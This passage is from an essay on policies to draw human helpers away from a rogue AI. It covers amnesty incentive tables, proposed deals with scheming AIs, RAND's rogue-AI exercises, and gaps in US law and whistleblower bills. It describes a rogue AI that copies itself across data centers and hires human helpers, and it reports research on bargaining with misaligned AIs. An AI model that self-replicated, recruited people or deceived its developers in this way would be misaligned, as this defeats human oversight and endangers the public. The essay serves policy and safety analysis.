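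A court can also imprison a mafia's bosses, but it can't imprison an AI. The AI might be running in several places at once, so finding one data center would not end the threat if copies survived elsewhere. According to writing on offense and defense, an AI also needs only one route to success, so exposing the helpers on every other route might not stop it. Information that leads investigators to machines and money would therefore be more useful than testimony, except in cases against human owners and organizers.

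### If the defenders might lose

South Vietnam's government fell, and its promises to the ralliers became worthless. A helper would similarly doubt the defenders' promises if the AI seemed to be winning. Let w be the chance that the defenders win and k the chance that they keep their promise if they do. The chance that the helper gets what was promised is then p = w·k. With w = 0.7 and k = 0.95, p is 0.665, which is below the 0.84 that the guerrilla in the first section needed.

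But the value of staying also depends on who wins. In this example, L is still 10, D is 40 and k is 0.95, and a helper who stays goes to prison if the defenders win, which he values at −20. If the AI wins, he might expect a reward worth 10, or he might expect it to treat him as badly as it would treat a defector, which he values at −40.

| Chance that the defenders win | Value of leaving | Value of staying if the AI rewards helpers | Value of staying if it harms them |
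|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −16.3 | −5 | −30 |
| 0.7 | −6.8 | −11 | −26 |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | −17 | −22 |

The helper who expects the AI to reward him if it wins leaves only if he puts the defenders' chance of winning above about 0.65. The one who expects the AI to harm him leaves however slim their chance is. The numbers are invented, and a real helper might think he would suffer more if he defected than if he stayed. Still, they suggest that defenders who look weak should boast less about their strength and put more effort into asking helpers why an AI would look after them once it had won.

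### Offers to the AI itself

Some researchers propose making an offer to the AI instead. *Model Amnesty Project* suggests an amnesty for AIs that pursue their own aims, if they reveal themselves and obey the law. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* focuses on misaligned AIs too weak to have much chance of taking over. Such an AI might reveal how it deceives its developers or report security flaws, and in return the company would donate to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. The AI would have even more reason than a guerrilla to doubt the promise. It isn't a legal person, so it can't enforce a contract. It may also be unable to tell a real offer from a test, because developers often test models with fictional scenarios. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* treats credibility as a key uncertainty, and nobody is sure what an AI would want. Transformer's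 *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment in which researchers let Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, object to tasks in exchange for donations of up to $4,000 to causes it chose. It accepted the offer more than 75 percent of the time, but the money changed its behavior no more than a chance to take its objections to Anthropic's head of model welfare did. Human helpers are easier to bargain with, because their wants are familiar and they can hire a lawyer.

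### The RAND exercises

RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercises are among the few attempts to rehearse a government's response to a rogue AI. Smith and colleagues ran the two-hour scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. The participants, 50 in all, included analysts and current and former officials, and played the president's senior security advisers. In the first half, a cyberattack of unknown origin struck vehicles, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading around the world.

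Smith and colleagues never mention people working for the AI, informants or an amnesty. The players wanted better ways to trace attacks, shut down vulnerable machines, restore essential services and strike back at the AI. All four groups wanted a secret channel to China. They also wanted to understand the AI's motives so that they could communicate with it, but they apparently didn't consider talking to anyone helping it.

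In two of the exercises, players discussed what the public might do. Some thought civilians could help by destroying dangerous machines, while others worried that they would destroy equipment needed for the recovery. Nobody seems to have asked whether some civilians might side with the AI.

This doesn't mean the players rejected the idea of a defection program. The scenario included no human helpers, and the AI in it could already control robots and factories. Someone may also have raised the subject without it appearing in the published summary. But the factories would still have had managers and technicians, at least at first, and the players might have learned something by trying to contact them.

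### What the law already allows

Many of the things a helper would likely do for a rogue AI, such as fraud, hacking or money laundering, are already crimes no matter who gives the orders. Prosecutors in the United States could offer him immunity or a plea agreement, as they do with members of the Mafia. The witness protection program covers cases of organized crime and other serious offenses, so it could protect him if he were going to testify.

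These laws fit poorly in places because they were written for cases where the other side is made up of people. Federal rules on reduced sentences reward help in investigating or prosecuting "another person". A helper who led agents to the AI's servers but accused nobody might not qualify, though prosecutors could charge him with a lesser crime instead. Witness protection is meant for people who may testify in official proceedings, and there might be no trial if the only culprit is software. Conspiracy requires at least two people, so someone who dealt only with an AI might not be guilty of it, which would leave prosecutors with less to bargain with. These conclusions are based on the wording of the laws, and courts have not yet applied that wording to a rogue AI's helpers.

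Reward programs have gaps too. The State Department has offered up to $10 million for information about hackers who attack critical American infrastructure, but only if the hackers work for a foreign government.

Employees who haven't committed a crime need instead to be able to report a dangerous system without losing their jobs or savings. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses his case to show how little the law protected him.

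No single federal law protects whistleblowers at private companies. Most state laws cover only reports of illegal conduct, and a dangerous AI system may not be illegal. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, does cover warnings about danger, but Sayidali and colleagues note that the danger has to be catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An engineer who finds that a model has copied itself to an outside server may not know whether the copy will do that much harm.

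Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, in May 2025. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken the law. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would cover current and former employees and contractors and give them six years to bring a claim. It would also limit the private arbitration that companies use to keep disputes out of court. Grassley's office says in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups have endorsed the bill.

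Congress had not passed the bill by early November 2026. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly the same protections in June as an amendment to the annual defense bill, and in late September Grassley tried to pass the standalone bill in the Senate by unanimous consent. The House has its own package of AI bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the package's sponsor hoped for a floor vote in December. After the midterm elections, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicted more attempts to regulate advanced AI, with their scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

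If it passes, Grassley's bill would protect people from retaliation by an employer, but it wouldn't amount to a defection program because it doesn't pardon crimes, move anyone to safety or pay rewards. It could be most useful before an AI goes rogue, or while its owner still denies that it has, because employees could then report the problem before they become accomplices.

### What is missing

A helper in late 2026 would have no published offer to consider. He would have to hire a lawyer and approach prosecutors without knowing whether he would get a deal or on what terms. Chieu Hoi and Colombia's program at least let fighters know that they could surrender and roughly what they would get. A government could publish similar terms for a rogue AI's helpers, including those whose information would never lead to a trial, and set up emergency protection for them before anyone needed it.

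Borders are another problem. An AI could hire a driver in one country and rent servers in another, and a promise from American prosecutors would not stop a different government from charging the driver. Colombian paramilitary commanders made a deal with their own government and were still prosecuted in American courts. Several governments would have to agree to honor one another's promises, which would be difficult to arrange during a crisis.

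The helper would also need a safe way to respond. An amnesty offer sent to his phone could come from the police or from the AI as a test of his loyalty, so he would have good reason to ignore it. He wouldn't have to trust the message if governments publicized the terms in advance, made sure police officers knew about the offer, and let people accept it in person at any station.
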